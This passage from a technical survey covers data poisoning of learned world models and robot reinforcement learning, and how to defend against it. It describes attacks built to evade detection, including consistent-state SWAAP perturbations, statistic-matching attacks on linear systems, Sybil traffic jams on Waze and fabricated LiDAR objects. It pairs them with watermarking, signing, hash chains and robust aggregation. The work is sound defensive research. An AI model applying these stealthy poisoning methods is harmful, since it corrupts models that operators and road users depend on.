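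Hu and colleagues built a version of SWAAP that keeps successive states equal. Whenever the attacker alters a next state, the same altered state $\tilde s'_t$ also becomes the current state of the following record. The attacker then lines up the training gradient of two prediction errors with the harmful model, instead of one:

$$\|\tilde s'_t - P_{\psi_0}(s_t,a_t)\|^2 + \|s'_{t+1} - P_{\psi_0}(\tilde s'_t,a_{t+1})\|^2$$

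The left term is the error of the step into the false state, and the right term is the error of the step out of it. The results on humanoid-walk were as follows.

| Condition | Poisoned share | Return | Data-level deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 868 ± 15 | 0.090 ± 0.005 |
| SWAAP, successive states can disagree | 10% | 775 ± 50 | 0.090 ± 0.005 |
| SWAAP, successive states agree | 5% | 784 ± 19 | 0.102 ± 0.007 |

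Hu and colleagues describe the consistent attack as weaker, but it lowered the return by almost as much as the ordinary attack with half the poisoned share. Its clearer weakness was in stealth, since it raised data-level deviation from about 0.090 to 0.102, whereas the ordinary attack left it unchanged to three decimal places. Each alteration changes two neighbouring records, so a 5% share affects about a tenth of the buffer. If the other nine tenths kept the clean average, the affected records would have an average deviation of about 0.21, more than twice the clean figure. A residual filter might catch some of them, so the two checks could work better together than either does alone.

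One task is not enough to settle this, and the two attacks used different shares. The clean figure of 0.090 also comes from the main experiment, not from a clean copy of the data used for the consistent attack. Hu and colleagues did not report running their CUSUM detector on the consistent records. A fair comparison would run both attacks at the same share and stealth weight on several tasks.

### Speed, energy and contact

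Physical limits apply whether or not the model has seen a situation before. A cart with a top speed of 2 m/s cannot travel 3 m in one second. It also can't gain more energy than its motor and gravity supply:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}M(v'^2 - v^2) \le W_{\text{motor}} + W_{\text{gravity}}$$

Here $M$ is the cart's mass, $v$ and $v'$ are its speeds before and after the step, and $W$ is the energy each source provides. Suppose the cart weighs 20 kg and its motor delivers at most 50 watts. Starting from rest on a level track, it can have at most 50 joules of kinetic energy after one second, or a speed of about 2.2 m/s. A speed of 3 m/s would require 90 joules, so a record that shows it must be wrong. Contact rules similarly rule out records in which a gripper lifts a cup it isn't touching or a box passes through a wall.

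These physical limits stay valid when the floor gets wet, but they are loose. If the cart could physically move from 0 to 1.50 m per command, an attacker with 10% of the records could lower the estimate by 10 cm without violating them. The residual filter with a threshold of 0.20 m limited the same attacker to about 2 cm.

An energy check can sometimes expose a staged record, which no integrity check can do. If someone shoves the cart, it moves 1.20 m while the motor supplies only enough energy for 1.00 m. The check works only if the defender has an accurate motor log and knows the friction well. It would not expose an attacker who oils the track, because the cart then needs less energy.

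Checking records against physical law is harder when a world model stores only latent states, because none of the 512 numbers in each state directly gives a speed or mass. The defender needs the raw sensor readings or a reliable way to recover physical quantities from the latent state. Wang and colleagues point out that models that represent objects or occupied space make geometry more explicit but depend on correct detection and tracking.

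### Independent sensors

Suppose a ceiling camera and a laser rangefinder both measure the cart's displacement, each with a random error of about 5 cm. Their readings will typically differ by about 7 cm (5 cm times the square root of 2). If an attacker changes the rangefinder's reading by 20 cm but not the camera's, the gap will typically be about 20 cm, nearly three times the usual one. A 5 cm change would be hard to distinguish from random error in a single record.

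Sensors that haven't been tampered with can disagree too. On a wet track, a wheel counter may report 1.00 m because the wheels turned that far, while the camera correctly shows that the vehicle moved 0.70 m. The defender therefore has to know what each sensor measures, and compare sensors that measure the same quantity but fail for different reasons.

Checking whether two sensors agree does not expose a staged record, because a shove really does move the cart as far as both sensors report. Agreement between different machines reporting on the same place can also mislead, because one attacker may control several of the accounts.

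### Inferring the action from the outcome

An *inverse model* takes two successive states and estimates the action that led from one to the other. The defender then compares this estimate with the logged action. If the cart moved left but the log contains a command to move right, either one of the records is false or something else acted on the cart.

This check suits the swapped actions in Daze. An inverse model trained on steps without the trigger could flag many of them, but it could also flag the non-malicious mismatches that a safety filter causes.

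For the cart, the check adds nothing to a residual filter. A displacement of 0.80 m implies a command of 0.80 m, so the inferred command differs from the logged one by the same 20 cm as the residual. The check is more useful if the inverse model is trained on separate data, or if large changes in the state would otherwise hide a small effect of the action. It fails where several actions have the same result, as when a robot pressed against a wall stays in place whether it pushes gently or hard.

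### Statistical tests on linear systems

Russo tested a version of the action check that works on a whole batch of records. The true system is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action and $w_t$ random noise. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, and $B$ describes the effect of the action. The victim estimates both by minimising the squared error. In one of Russo's attacks, the attacker replaces every logged action with a fresh random number from the same distribution. Each logged action looks normal, but the actions no longer explain the outcomes, and with enough records the victim's estimate of $B$ falls to zero.

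To detect this, the defender fits the data twice, once with the logged actions and once without them, and adds up the squared residuals of each fit:

$$F = \frac{(E_{\text{without}} - E_{\text{with}})/k}{E_{\text{with}}/m}$$

$E$ is the sum of squared residuals, $k$ is the number of coefficients in $B$, and $m$ is roughly the number of records minus the number of fitted coefficients. A large $F$ means the actions help explain what happened. In Russo's example, with one state and one action, $F$ was 29 for 100 true records and 0.6 after the swap. With 1,000 records, $F$ was 233 before the swap and 0.15 after. In a conventional test, a value above about 4 counts as evidence that the actions matter.

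The contrast is so sharp only because the attacker replaced every action. If the attacker had replaced one action in ten, the expected $F$ for 100 records would, by a rough calculation, fall only from about 26 to about 20, and the batch would pass easily.

Russo also examined the residuals after fitting. If the attacker chooses the changes without knowing the noise, the expected squared residual cannot fall and will usually rise, so a defender who knows the noise level can test for the increase. This test easily caught an attacker who kept the changes small but did nothing to hide their effect on the residuals.

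An altered state also leaves a correlation between successive residuals, because it enters both, as the outcome of one step and the starting point of the next. Russo's systems have random disturbances but exact sensors. On a real machine, ordinary sensor error would leave a similar correlation, since an overestimated position makes one displacement too long and the next too short.

Russo then designed an attack that passes all these tests at once. The attacker maximises the error in the estimates of $A$ and $B$ while keeping several quantities within a fixed percentage of their clean values: the size of the data, the squared residuals, $F$, and the correlations between residuals up to 25 steps apart. With a limit of 5% and 500 records from a system with four state variables, the test statistics showed no sign of tampering. The average error, measured by matrix norm, was about 2 in $A$ and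 0.15 in $B$.

That attacker could alter every record, so the result doesn't show what someone with a 10% share could do. Russo's preliminary results also suggest that the limit on $F$ shifted the error from $B$ to $A$. If so, the action check failed to detect the attack but still protected the estimate of what the actions do.

### Private test signals

Russo's attacker succeeds partly because all the evidence is available before the attack. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, similarly shows that passive checks can be ineffective against someone who knows the model and has access to some of its inputs and outputs. It proposes active detection instead, in which the defender changes how the system behaves to expose an attack.

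Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli introduced the best-known form of this idea in 2009, to detect replay attacks on control systems. In such an attack, as Sinopoli, in *Secure Control Against replay Attacks*, explains, the attacker records normal sensor readings for a while and plays them back while disrupting the plant, much as a burglar might loop a security video. The old readings obey every physical law and agree with each other. To catch them, the defender proceeds as follows:

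1. The agent chooses an action as usual and adds a small random variation.
2. It executes the sum and keeps the variation secret.
3. The defender checks whether the recorded outcomes follow the secret variations.

Control engineers call the added variation a *watermark*. Suppose the cart now accepts commands of any length and receives the command $1 + e_i$ metres, where $e_i$ is random with a typical size of 5 cm. Each recorded displacement $d_i$ also has a random error of 5 cm. The defender estimates how strongly the displacements respond to the signal:

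$$b = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,(d_i - \bar d)}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average displacement. For true records, $b$ is about 1, because an extra centimetre in the command adds a centimetre to the displacement. For fabricated records it is about 0, since the attacker does not know $e_i$. The standard error of $b$, which is how much it typically varies by chance, is the noise divided by the signal and by the square root of the number of records. With equal signal and noise and 100 true records, that is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$.

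If all 100 records are fabricated, $b$ drops from 1 to 0, which is ten standard errors and easy to detect. If only ten are fabricated, $b$ drops to 0.9, which is one standard error and could easily be chance. To detect a 10% share of fabricated records at five standard errors, the defender needs about 2,500 records.

Testing the records from one place at a time can help. If the ten fabricated records are the only ones from the last metre before the dock, a test on those ten will show a drop of about three standard errors. But testing many places will produce more false alarms.

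A weaker signal disturbs the cart less but requires far more data. With a 1 cm signal and 5 cm of noise, detecting a wholly fabricated batch at five standard errors takes 625 records, and detecting a 10% share takes 62,500. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for balancing detection against control performance in a linear system whose parameters are initially unknown. The algorithm learns the parameters during operation and provably converges to the best signal. *DynaMark* (2025) uses a program trained by reinforcement learning to adjust the strength of the signal, and was tested on a linear system, a nonlinear one and a setup that includes real hardware.

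### Shifted outcomes keep the signal

The signal test misses an attacker who lets the event happen and then shifts its outcome. If the attacker subtracts 20 cm from every true displacement, the records become

$$d_i = 1 + e_i + \text{noise} - 0.20$$

The average falls to 0.80 m, but an extra centimetre in the command still adds a centimetre to the displacement, so $b$ remains 1. This test will not detect the shift, however many records the defender collects.

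The attack model in *Covariance-Robust Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) covers some cases in between. The attacker can mute the true output partly or completely and add a simulated output that follows the system's dynamics. For the cart, muting 80% of the true displacement would lower $b$ to 0.2, while only adding a false displacement would leave $b$ at 1.

Control engineers have stronger tests. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) describes detectors that provably catch any attack whose distortion, measured by its average square, does not fade over time, and it cites a demonstration on a real autonomous vehicle. Such guarantees typically depend on known dynamics. An engineer who knows that the command moves the cart 1.00 m can see that 0.80 m is wrong, but a world model is learning online because that distance may have changed.

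Even with known dynamics, the test has to allow for outside forces. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) distinguished sensor attacks from wind in simulations of autonomous vehicles by including the wind disturbance in the model, whereas badly designed tests could not tell the two apart.

SWAAP is closer to a shift than to a replay, because its attacker starts from the true next state and changes it by a limited amount. The altered records would therefore probably keep much of the response to a secret signal. In a batch of 5,000 records with equal signal and noise, fabricating 10% of the records would lower $b$ by about seven standard errors, but there is no reason to expect a similar drop from SWAAP.

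Secrecy is also harder to keep in a training log than in a sensor. The log normally contains the action the agent executed, including the variation, because the model can't learn accurately without it. Anyone who can read the log can fabricate displacements 20 cm less than commanded, and $b$ will again be 1. The defender has to run the test before the records reach the log, or store the variations separately and combine them with the records only for training.

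### A test signal with learned dynamics

Parameshwaran and colleagues replaced the known equations with a learned latent model. Their simulated robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The attacker replaces the live camera images with old ones, but the robot's joint sensors remain trustworthy. An encoder turns each image into 64 numbers, and the model predicts the next four latent states from the commands the robot executed, including the secret signal. A detector similar to CUSUM accumulates the residuals, and a separate calculation uses them to update the probability of an attack.

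Their analysis shows that a replay can leave the average residual unchanged but makes the residuals more spread out, because the old images contain the response to an old signal and lack the response to the current one. For the cart with equal signal and noise variance, the old signal, the missing new signal and the noise contribute equally, so the total variance is three times the normal one.

When the signal varied the robot's actions, the estimated probability of attack crossed the alarm threshold only after the replay began in 29 of 30 episodes. The median delay was 1.23 seconds. In the remaining episode, the probability crossed the threshold both before and after the replay began. Without the signal, the system detected none of 30 replays using the same learned model.

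With the signal on, 6 of 30 clean episodes triggered false alarms, compared with none when it was off. With so few episodes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 39%. During operation, a false alarm stops the robot. In a training pipeline that discarded every flagged episode, false alarms would remove perhaps a fifth of the true data. The signal was also not always small. Its standard deviation could reach 0.3 in each direction of movement, on a scale where commands run from −1 to 1.

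The result applies to replays in one simulated task, in which the attacker replaced the entire camera stream. It doesn't show that the method would find a few false records in a large buffer. Since the joint sensors were trustworthy, simply comparing the arm's position in the image with the joint angles might also have worked, but Parameshwaran and colleagues did not report that comparison.

### Repeating a surprising action

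An agent can check a doubtful record by repeating the action while a trusted sensor or a person observes the result. Suppose a record near the dock gives a displacement of 0.80 m. The cart returns to the same place, repeats the command four times and moves 1.00 m on average. The random error is 5 cm for the original record and 2.5 cm for the average of four, which combine to about 5.6 cm. The 20 cm gap is more than three times the combined error, so either the record is false or the condition that caused it has gone. If the repeats average 0.80 m instead, the track has probably changed and the record belongs in the buffer.

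Repeating a trial shows whether a condition lasts, so an attacker who shoved the cart during data collection has to shove it again during every repeat. The defender can make this harder by choosing the times at random.

Rare events take more repeats to check. If the wheels slip on one command in ten, there is a 66% chance of seeing no slip in four repeats, even when the original record is true. The cart would need 29 repeats to bring that chance below 5%. Some actions are too dangerous to repeat, such as the manoeuvre that made a car skid on a public road. The agent may be able to repeat them at lower speed or in a protected area, but the result then applies to slightly different conditions.

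A stealthy attacker also avoids creating records that look surprising, so the agent should repeat some ordinary actions chosen at random. With 5 cm of noise, no number of repeats can prove that a particular record contains a false shift of 5 cm. But the defender can compare the average of the repeats with the average of the buffer's records for the same place. The average of ten records all shifted by 5 cm would differ from the average of ten trusted repeats by a little over two standard errors, which is enough to justify more repeats before the next update.

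## Verifying who recorded the experience

A second sensor or a repeat trial can expose a false record only if the defender knows where the second reading came from, because an attacker who can write to the log can invent both readings. Cryptography can establish which device produced a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the record is true. If the cart's position sensor has come loose and reports 6.20 m when the cart is at 6.00 m, a valid signature proves only that this sensor reported 6.20 m.

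### How a sensor signs a reading

Signing relies on a hash function and a pair of keys. A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short number, the hash. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same hash. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can check them but not create them. For the cart, signing could work as follows:

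1. At the factory, the position sensor generates its own pair of keys. The private key never leaves the sensor, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that links the public key to the sensor's serial number.
2. For every reading, the sensor adds the time and a counter that rises by one.
3. The sensor computes a hash of the reading, the time and the counter, and signs the hash with the private key.
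4. The cart stores the reading with its signature. Anyone who has the public key can confirm that this sensor produced exactly these numbers.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes an Apple camera sensor that works in much this way. It signs

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(R \,\|\, h)$$

where $R$ is the raw pixel data, $h$ is a hash of the time and other identifying data, and $\|$ joins the two end to end. A separate security chip then signs a commitment to $\sigma$ together with some of the camera's settings. That the private key never leaves the sensor is Apple's own statement.

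An attacker could still alter the action in a transition if only the camera images were signed. The motor controller would also have to sign the command it executed, with a counter that matches it to the images before and after. The sensor signs an image, so its signature doesn't cover the latent state that an encoder computes from that image. Apple has a similar problem because people look at processed pictures instead of raw pixels, so its servers check the signatures, process the raw data and sign the result. A trainer could likewise run the encoder on the signed images just before each update. The fresh encodings would overwrite the next states that the SWAAP attacker replaces in the buffer. However, the operator would have to store the images, each of which takes up far more space than a 512-number latent state.

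How early a reading is signed also matters. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) found on a real robot arm that telemetry can be false even when its authentication is valid. They recommend that the sensing element itself sign each reading together with a counter. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a camera design in which a protected part of the main chip processes and signs the image, so the ordinary operating system never handles an unsigned image. For small, cheap devices, *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) replaces the trusted software between sensor and processor with a simple controller that can perform only one fixed task.

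### How a hash chain exposes edits and deletions

In a *hash chain*, every record contains the hash of the record before it. Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, uses such a chain for robot logs. The hash of record $i$ is

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(v_i,\; i,\; h_{i-1},\; u_i)$$

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, $v_i$ is the version of the file format and $u_i$ is the content of the record. Suppose the cart's log has 100 records and an attacker changes a displacement in record 40. The record no longer matches its own hash. If the attacker recomputes $h_{40}$, it no longer matches the copy in record 41, and so on to the end of the log. An attacker who recomputes all 61 hashes gets a consistent chain, but its last hash differs from the original $h_{100}$. A trainer who kept a copy of $h_{100}$ somewhere else will notice.

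Li tested this on 103 simulated trajectories of a humanoid robot, with 50 records from each. In separate trials, Li changed one record, deleted one from the middle, swapped two neighbours or duplicated one. The program detected all 412 corruptions, while a plain log that checked only the file format detected none. The chain added 1.72% to the storage, and checking 50 records took about 27 milliseconds. Writing them took almost 0.9 seconds because the prototype rechecks the whole log before it adds a record. That is too slow for a robot that logs many records per second, though Li describes ways to avoid the repeated work. Any correctly programmed chain should catch these four changes, so the perfect detection rate shows that the program works but doesn't show whether it would withstand a determined attacker.

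Cutting records off the end is harder to detect. If an attacker deletes the last ten records, the remaining 90 still form a valid chain. An attacker who controls the whole log can also replace it with a new one. To detect either attack, the trainer needs the last hash, or at least the number of records, from a source the attacker can't change. The robot decision log in *AuthGuard-R* (2026) periodically signs the latest hash or sends it to a separate service. The interval determines how much recent history an attacker could remove unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* suggests doing this after every privileged action in high-risk deployments, and once per mission in a low-risk simulator.

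A fleet operator may prefer a *Merkle tree*, a type of tamper-evident log reviewed in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026). The program hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. Only that final hash has to go to the trusted service. The trainer can then check one record out of 5,000 using about 13 other hashes instead of the full log.

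None of these structures helps with records written after an attacker has taken over the machine. As *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explains, a hash chain protects entries written before the break-in. The attacker can still add false records to the end of the chain in the normal way, and the chain will remain valid.

### What the trainer checks before an update

With signed readings and a hash chain, a trainer could check a new batch like this:

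1. Look up the certificate of every device that contributed, and reject devices the operator has not approved or has since revoked.
2. Check the signature on every reading.
3. Check the counters. A repeated number suggests that someone has replayed an old reading, and a gap suggests a deletion or a lost message.
4. Recompute the hash chain and compare its last hash with the copy on the separate server.
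5. Rebuild the transitions from the signed readings, including any latent states.
6. Train only on the records that pass, and keep the others for investigation.

Official guidance recommends similar precautions for AI training data in general. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises developers to keep a signed, append-only database of where data came from, and to have anyone who revises the data sign the new version. Before each training run, developers should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the whole database. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure,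 among others.

The guidance also says that verification and validation are necessary each time new data enters the model, which for a world model that learns online means at every update. Aborting is sensible in a data centre but can be a poor response for a robot that needs to adapt. An attacker who can damage one record could stop all learning, and a car that has lost grip would keep driving with its old model. An operator could reduce this risk by excluding only the affected trip.

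The NSA guidance's advice on telling natural change from poisoning is less suitable for world models. It suggests that slow changes are more likely to be natural and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. But natural changes can also be abrupt, such as a floor getting wet overnight, and the attackers in Kloft and Laskov's analysis proceed in small steps.

The table summarises what each mechanism can expose if readings carry a counter and the last hash is on a server the attacker can't reach.

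| What the attacker does | Signed readings | Hash chain |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a stored reading | Yes | Yes |
| Invents a reading without a valid key | Yes | Only if the attacker adds it after the robot has sent the last hash |
| Deletes a reading from the middle of the log | Yes, through the gap in the counter | Yes |
| Cuts off the end of the log | Only once a later reading arrives | Yes, up to the last hash sent |
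| Submits an old, genuine reading again | Yes, through the repeated counter | Not by itself |
| Takes control of the sensor or its key | No | No, except for changes to earlier records |
| Stages the event | No | No |

The last two rows matter most for an attacker with physical access. If someone holds a printed photograph in front of the cart's camera, the camera still produces a valid signature for the pixels it received. According to the guidance, cryptographically secured information about a file's origin does not show whether its content is true. More elaborate cryptography has the same limit. *Hermes Seal* (2026) lets a vehicle prove that it computed its perception outputs correctly without revealing its model, but the proof assumes that the inputs are genuine sensor data and does not verify this.

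### Averaging over many robots

A certificate also does nothing against a contributor who owns an approved robot and lies. In pooled learning, the operator can instead compare contributors with each other. Suppose nine robots of the same type report how far one command moves them. Seven honest robots report 1.00 m and two false ones report 0.60 m. The mean is

$$\frac{7 \times 1.00 + 2 \times 0.60}{9} = 0.91 \text{ m}$$

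but the median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is still 1.00 m. Statisticians call the median *robust* because a minority of bad values, however extreme, can't move it far. The *trimmed mean* has the same property. It discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest.

In practice honest robots disagree slightly, which gives the attacker some influence. If the honest reports vary randomly by about 5 cm, two very low reports make the third-lowest honest report the median of the nine, which is about 1.8 cm too low on average. The two attackers can't shift the median any further, whether they report 0.60 m or minus 100 m.

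If the attacker registers eight false robots instead of two, the eighth of the fifteen ordered reports is false, and the median drops to 0.60 m. The mean would be 0.79 m, so the median now has the larger error. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many. Robust averaging methods such as the median depend on fewer than half of the contributors being dishonest but include no way to check this, so the operator has to limit the number of identities an attacker can obtain.

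Certificates help here, even though they can't prove honesty. If each robot can contribute only with the key from its factory-made sensor, the attacker needs eight robots or eight stolen keys instead of eight email addresses. The operator must also give each robot one vote, because if the median is taken over individual records, a single robot can outvote the rest by uploading enough of them.

The NSA guidance relies on the same principle when it advises developers who use open-web data to trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. How well this works depends on how much websites cost. The guidance also reports that an attacker could gain enough influence over one large image dataset for as little as $60 by buying expired domains that the dataset still points to.

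### A thousand cars on one server

Traffic maps are an example of a system in which identities are easy to create. They learn current road speeds by combining experience from many users' phones, and drivers change their routes in response, although the maps are not world models used for planning.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested the navigation app Waze with simulated phones that reported false positions. They chose remote roads, mostly worked between 3 and 5 in the morning, and stopped whenever a real user came near. On an empty road, a single slow virtual car created a traffic jam on the map. This worked on every road they tried, including 18 roads across five US states and British Columbia. They then ran 1,000 virtual cars on one ordinary server, using 2% of its processing power, and sent them along a Texas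 highway at 15 mph. The jam appeared after five minutes and lasted the whole hour of the test.

To find out how Waze combined conflicting reports, Wang and colleagues sent $N_s$ slow and $N_f$ fast virtual cars down the same road. The displayed speed closely followed the formula

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{major}} \cdot \max(N_s, N_f) + S_{\text{avg}} \cdot \min(N_s, N_f)}{N_s + N_f}$$

where $S_{\text{major}}$ is the speed of the larger group and $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the ordinary average. With one car at 10 mph and two at 30 mph, the formula gives 27.8 mph, compared with an average of 23.3. With two slow cars and one fast one, it gives 12.2 mph, compared with 16.7. Like the median, the rule resists a false minority but magnifies the effect of a false majority. In one test, three slow virtual cars that returned every ten minutes kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes, although two fast ones passed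 just as often.

Wang and colleagues propose a defence based on physical proximity:

1. When two phones claim to be close together, the server tells one to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi.
2. The other phone sends the code back to the server, which it can do only if it is near enough to receive it. In a driving test at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres.
3. The server records each successful meeting as a link between the two accounts.
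4. Starting from a few trusted points, such as Wi-Fi networks in known locations, a program ranks accounts by how easily a short random walk along the links reaches them.

An attacker can invent meetings between virtual cars, but a virtual car can't receive a real phone's signal. Virtual cars connect to honest users only through phones the attacker carries, so random walks rarely reach them. In a simulation with 10,000 honest users and 1,000 false ones, the ranking separated the two groups with an AUC above 0.98 when the attacker used one real phone. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to make the ranking no better than chance. The simulation used synthetic data on how often people meet, so the figures for a real city could differ. The method also works only if contributors meet, so it suits delivery robots in one warehouse better than vacuum cleaners in separate homes.

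A proximity check does not help if the attacker brings real phones. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert, whose handcart trick was mentioned earlier, showed himself pulling 99 smartphones through nearly empty streets in Berlin while Google Maps displayed a traffic jam. The phones were real and were moving slowly along the street, but they implied a false number of cars. A map operator could count phones that always move together as one vehicle, but this would also undercount the passengers' phones on a crowded bus, which may or may not matter for the traffic estimate. Weckert's work was an art project, so it did not establish how many phones the trick requires or how well it works on a busy road.

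### Cars that check each other's view

When several machines observe the same place, the operator can compare their observations. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies cars that exchange LiDAR data to see around obstacles. The attacker controls one participating car and wants another to detect a vehicle that isn't there or miss one that is. The cars use the shared data for live perception and do not learn a world model from it, but logs of such data could later become training records.

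Standard message security does not stop this attack, because the attacker changes the data before the car packages and protects the message. Zhang and colleagues tested the new attacks on shared raw data, or on features computed from it, in simulated traffic with three to five cooperating cars. Across 300 scenes for each type of attack, the attacks succeeded in 86% to 99% of cases. The researchers also tried them with three real cars on a test track, where the attacks could cause collisions and sudden braking.

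One defence requires each car to share a map that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. A program looks for areas that one car marks as free and another marks as occupied. It then merges the maps and compares them with the objects the shared system has detected. A car detected in a free area may be fabricated, and an occupied area with no detected object may mean that a real object was removed from the data.

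Zhang and colleagues report that this check detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%. For individual attacks in simulation, it caught 80% to 85% of invented objects, with false alarms at 2% to 3%, but only 38% of removed objects when the cars shared raw LiDAR data and 43% when they shared computed features. A missing car is the more dangerous error for a driver, and it could teach a world model that a lane is clear when it isn't.

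The check works only if at least one honest car can see the area in question. If two cars disagree, it may also be unclear which one is lying. Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote, but note that this is of limited use where honest cars are not in the majority. An attacker with several identities could therefore defeat this defence too. A later paper, *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), presents an attack that shifts objects slightly, evades anomaly detection and uses a planned sequence of changes to provoke unsafe driving. The paper also proposes checking individual objects, which detects small local changes better.

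A car must decide within a fraction of a second, but a trainer can hold a record until other vehicles have passed the same place and then compare it with theirs. This helps confirm a wall or a parked truck, but not a pedestrian who has since moved on.

### Reinforcement learning with dishonest participants

In *federated* learning, participants keep their records and send the server only what they compute from them. This protects privacy, but the server can't inspect the records, so the defence has to rely on the computed results.

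Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, consider $N$ agents that each collect $T$ records from the same environment. A share $\varepsilon$ of them, less than half, may send the server anything they like. Together the agents learn a table that gives the expected return of every action in every state. Each honest agent first averages over a whole batch of its own records, and the server combines the results with a trimmed mean. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the error is then at most

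$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda N T}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\lambda T}}$$

where $\lambda$ is how often an agent visits the least-visited combination of state and action. The first term is ordinary random error, which shrinks as more agents join. The second is the damage from dishonest agents, and it does not shrink if their share stays the same. With 100 agents and a dishonest share of 10%, the two terms are equal. With 10,000 agents, the first falls to a tenth of its size and the second remains as it was. Only more data per agent reduces both. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can avoid a cost of roughly this form.

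In the example of the nine robots, more data per agent reduces the effect of false reports. If each honest robot averages 100 measurements before reporting, its typical error falls from 5 cm to 0.5 cm. The honest reports then lie closer together, so the two false robots can move the median by about 0.2 cm instead of 1.8 cm. This assumes that the errors are random and that all the robots drive on the same kind of floor.

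*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) describes an attack that defeated both the median and the trimmed mean, as well as a method designed specifically for reinforcement learning. Participants send updates to the weights of a policy, and the attacker chooses false updates that turn the combined update as far as possible from its proper direction. This is compatible with Maity and Mitra's more favourable result, because their agents send carefully averaged estimates for a finite table, while honest updates to a neural network can differ widely and leave more room for false ones. A world model with millions of weights is closer to the neural network case.

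As a defence, Fang and colleagues divide the participants into groups according to a hash of their identity numbers, and each group trains its own policy. Each policy proposes an action, and the agent takes the most common one. If actions are continuous, it takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposals. A dishonest participant can corrupt only one group's policy, so with nine groups, four dishonest participants can corrupt at most four of the nine policies. Fang and colleagues prove that the change in a continuous action then stays within a bound. On three simple control tasks, the agents under attack earned rewards close to those of agents trained by ordinary averaging without an attack.

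The guarantee for continuous actions no longer holds once five robots are dishonest, whether the nine groups contain 90 robots or 9,000. Because this limit doesn't grow with the number of robots, fake identities are an even greater threat here than to a median over all robots. Using more groups would raise the limit but leave each group with less data to learn from.

An operator could apply the same idea to world models by training one per group and taking the median of their predictions, though Fang and colleagues tested only policies. The median can fail when robots work in different places. If eight groups have learned on dry floors and one on wet floors, the median prediction for a wet floor will be wrong even when every robot is honest. When Maity and Mitra extend their analysis to agents that each see only part of the environment, they require enough informed agents for every combination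 of state and action. The operator therefore needs an honest majority among the robots that travel the last metre before the loading dock.

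## Learning rules that limit the damage of undetected records

Some false records, especially staged ones, will pass every check. The damage they do then depends on the *learning rule*, the procedure that turns a buffer of records into new model weights. As the bias rule implies, squared-error training puts no limit on how far a single record can shift the model.

A learning rule has *bounded influence* if no record, or set of records below a stated size, can move the learned model beyond a limit. Let $\psi(D)$ be the weights learned from buffer $D$, and let $\tilde D$ be any buffer that differs from $D$ in at most $k$ records. Then the rule must satisfy

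$$\|\psi(\tilde D) - \psi(D)\| \le B_k$$

for some fixed $B_k$, however extreme the changed records are. The defender doesn't have to know which records are false. A median over many robots limits the influence of each robot in a similar way, but the rules below work on single records in one buffer.

### Trimming, clipping and down-weighting

*Trimming* discards the records that fit worst. For the cart, a trimming rule could fit $m$ to all 100 records, set aside the 20 with the largest residuals, refit to the other 80, and repeat until the selection stops changing. With ten false records of 0.80 m, the first fit gives 0.98 m. The false records have residuals of 0.18 m and the true ones 0.02 m, so the rule sets aside all ten false records and ten true ones, and the second fit gives 1.00 m.

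*Clipping* keeps every record but limits its pull. If the limit is $c$ = 0.05 m, a record 0.18 m from the estimate pulls no harder than one 0.05 m away. The estimate settles where the pulls balance:

$$90\,(1.00 - m) = 10 \times 0.05, \qquad \text{so } m \approx 0.994 \text{ m}$$

If the poisoned share $p$ is below one half and the sensor is exact, the error is at most $c\,p/(1-p)$. Kloft and Laskov's limit for a filter that learns from what it accepts has the same form.

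*Down-weighting* multiplies each squared residual by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of $\min(1, c/|\text{residual}|)$ has the same effect as clipping. Other weights depend on a record's source instead of its outcome.

The table shows the cart's estimate under three attacks.

| Learning rule | One record of −1.00 m | Ten records of 0.80 m | Sixty records of 0.80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.98 m | 0.98 m | 0.88 m |
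| Trimming, 20 records | 1.00 m | 1.00 m | 0.85 m |
| Clipping at 0.05 m | 0.9995 m | 0.994 m | 0.83 m |

Once most records are false, trimming and clipping do worse than the plain average, because the true records are the ones that fit badly.

Clipping also slows down learning from real change. Suppose each record moves $m$ one hundredth of the way towards the new displacement, and the floor turns slippery so that each command moves the cart only 0.70 m. Without clipping, $m$ falls from 1.00 to 0.75 m in about 180 records. With clipping at 0.05 m, it takes 500. With a frozen residual filter and a threshold of 0.20 m, $m$ would never reach 0.75 m, so the delay from clipping may be acceptable.

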